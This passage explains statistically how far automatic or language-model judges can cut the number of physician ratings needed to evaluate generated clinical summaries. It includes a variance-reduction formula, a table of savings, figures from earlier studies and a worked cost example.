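A judge can predict differences between texts, but it cannot predict the noise in one physician's score. Chaganty and colleagues include this in their formula for an older form of the method, known as control variates. The number of ratings needed falls by a factor of

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

where γ is the variance of the rater noise divided by the variance of true quality, and ρ is the judge's correlation with the average of infinitely many raters. If R is the reliability of a single rater, γ equals (1 − R)/R, and the factor simplifies to

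1 / (1 − ρ²R)

For a perfect judge, ρ is 1 and the factor is 1/(1 − R). With a single-rater reliability of 0.43, as in the earlier example of a panel of five, the factor is 1/0.57, or about 1.75. Physicians would therefore still have to provide 57 of every 100 ratings, even with a perfect judge. Its correlation with one physician's scores would be only 0.66 (the square root of 0.43), so no judge could reach the 0.7 needed to halve the work with these raters.

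| Reliability of one rater | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| 0.43 | 1.18 | 1.38 | 1.75 |
| 0.57 | 1.26 | 1.57 | 2.33 |
| 0.80 | 1.40 | 2.05 | 5.00 |

Chaganty and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimator using the same judge and ratings has a lower worst-case variance, so better statistics cannot overcome this limit. A scale with clearer anchors can help because it raises R.

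The formula also assumes that the errors in different ratings are independent. When a few physicians do all the rating, their strictness affects every score, and the correction shifts the judge's scores towards their standard. In the earlier example, where ten physicians divided 300 texts among themselves, the standard error of a system's average was 0.14. A perfect judge would lower it only to 0.13. Dividing the same 300 ratings among 15 physicians would lower it to 0.12 without any judge.

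### Savings in practice

Measured savings have been modest. Chaganty and colleagues collected about 10,000 judgments from crowd workers on news summaries and answers to web questions. The automatic metrics of the time, such as ROUGE, reduced the number of judgments needed by 7% to 13%. That number would have fallen by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 with the same metrics and noiseless raters, and by a factor of 2.4 to 7.3 with the actual raters and a perfect metric.

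The crowd workers also edited some summaries until they read well. The amount of editing was about a third as noisy as a score for overall quality, relative to the real differences between summaries, but editing cost 40 cents per summary instead of 15. Physicians could edit clinical notes in the same way, but a count of edits would treat a clumsy phrase and a wrong dose alike, so it could not replace a question about harm.

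In the translation data, the best metrics saved 15.5% of the ratings for English to German and 13.5% for English to Russian. These savings are small partly because Gao and colleagues compared systems, so the savings depended on how well the metric predicted the difference between two systems' scores for the same text. Metrics predict these differences less well than the scores themselves. Across the six datasets, the average correlation was 0.17 to 0.25 for differences and 0.27 to 0.43 for scores. Rating both systems on the same texts was still better, because using different texts raised the variance of the human comparison by 16% to 181%.

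*Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference* lists ratings of language-model output among the method's uses, but no clinical study of generated text appears to have measured how many ratings it saves. The PDSQI-9 results allow a rough estimate. The best judge's ICC of 0.818 with the panel of seven physicians corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69 with the panel and about 0.55 with a single physician. With many unrated summaries, a correlation of 0.55 would save about 30% of the ratings. This estimate may be too high, because the ICC probably pools ratings of different qualities.

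Suppose a hospital plans to have physicians rate 420 summaries once each and has another 2,000 that no physician will rate. With this judge, about 310 physician ratings would give the same precision. If physician time costs $100 an hour, the hospital would save about $2,000 on ratings, and running the judge seven times on every summary would cost about $800. At $25 an hour, the hospital would save only $500 on ratings, so the judge would cost more than it saved unless it was run only once on each summary.

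A team with few expert ratings can also use them to fine-tune a judge, as Buckley and colleagues did. The fine-tuned judge's remaining errors may not average out to zero, so the team may want to correct the judge's scores as well. That requires a new random sample of ratings, because a judge tends to fit its own training examples unusually well, and the gap between human and machine scores on those examples would look too small.

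The correction also works for the share of notes with a serious error, but choosing which notes physicians read can save more reading. In the example where the judge flagged 1,000 of 10,000 notes, using the flags only to correct the estimate from a random sample would save about 20% of the reading. Using them to choose the notes would save about half, because a random sample of 100 would include only about ten flagged notes.
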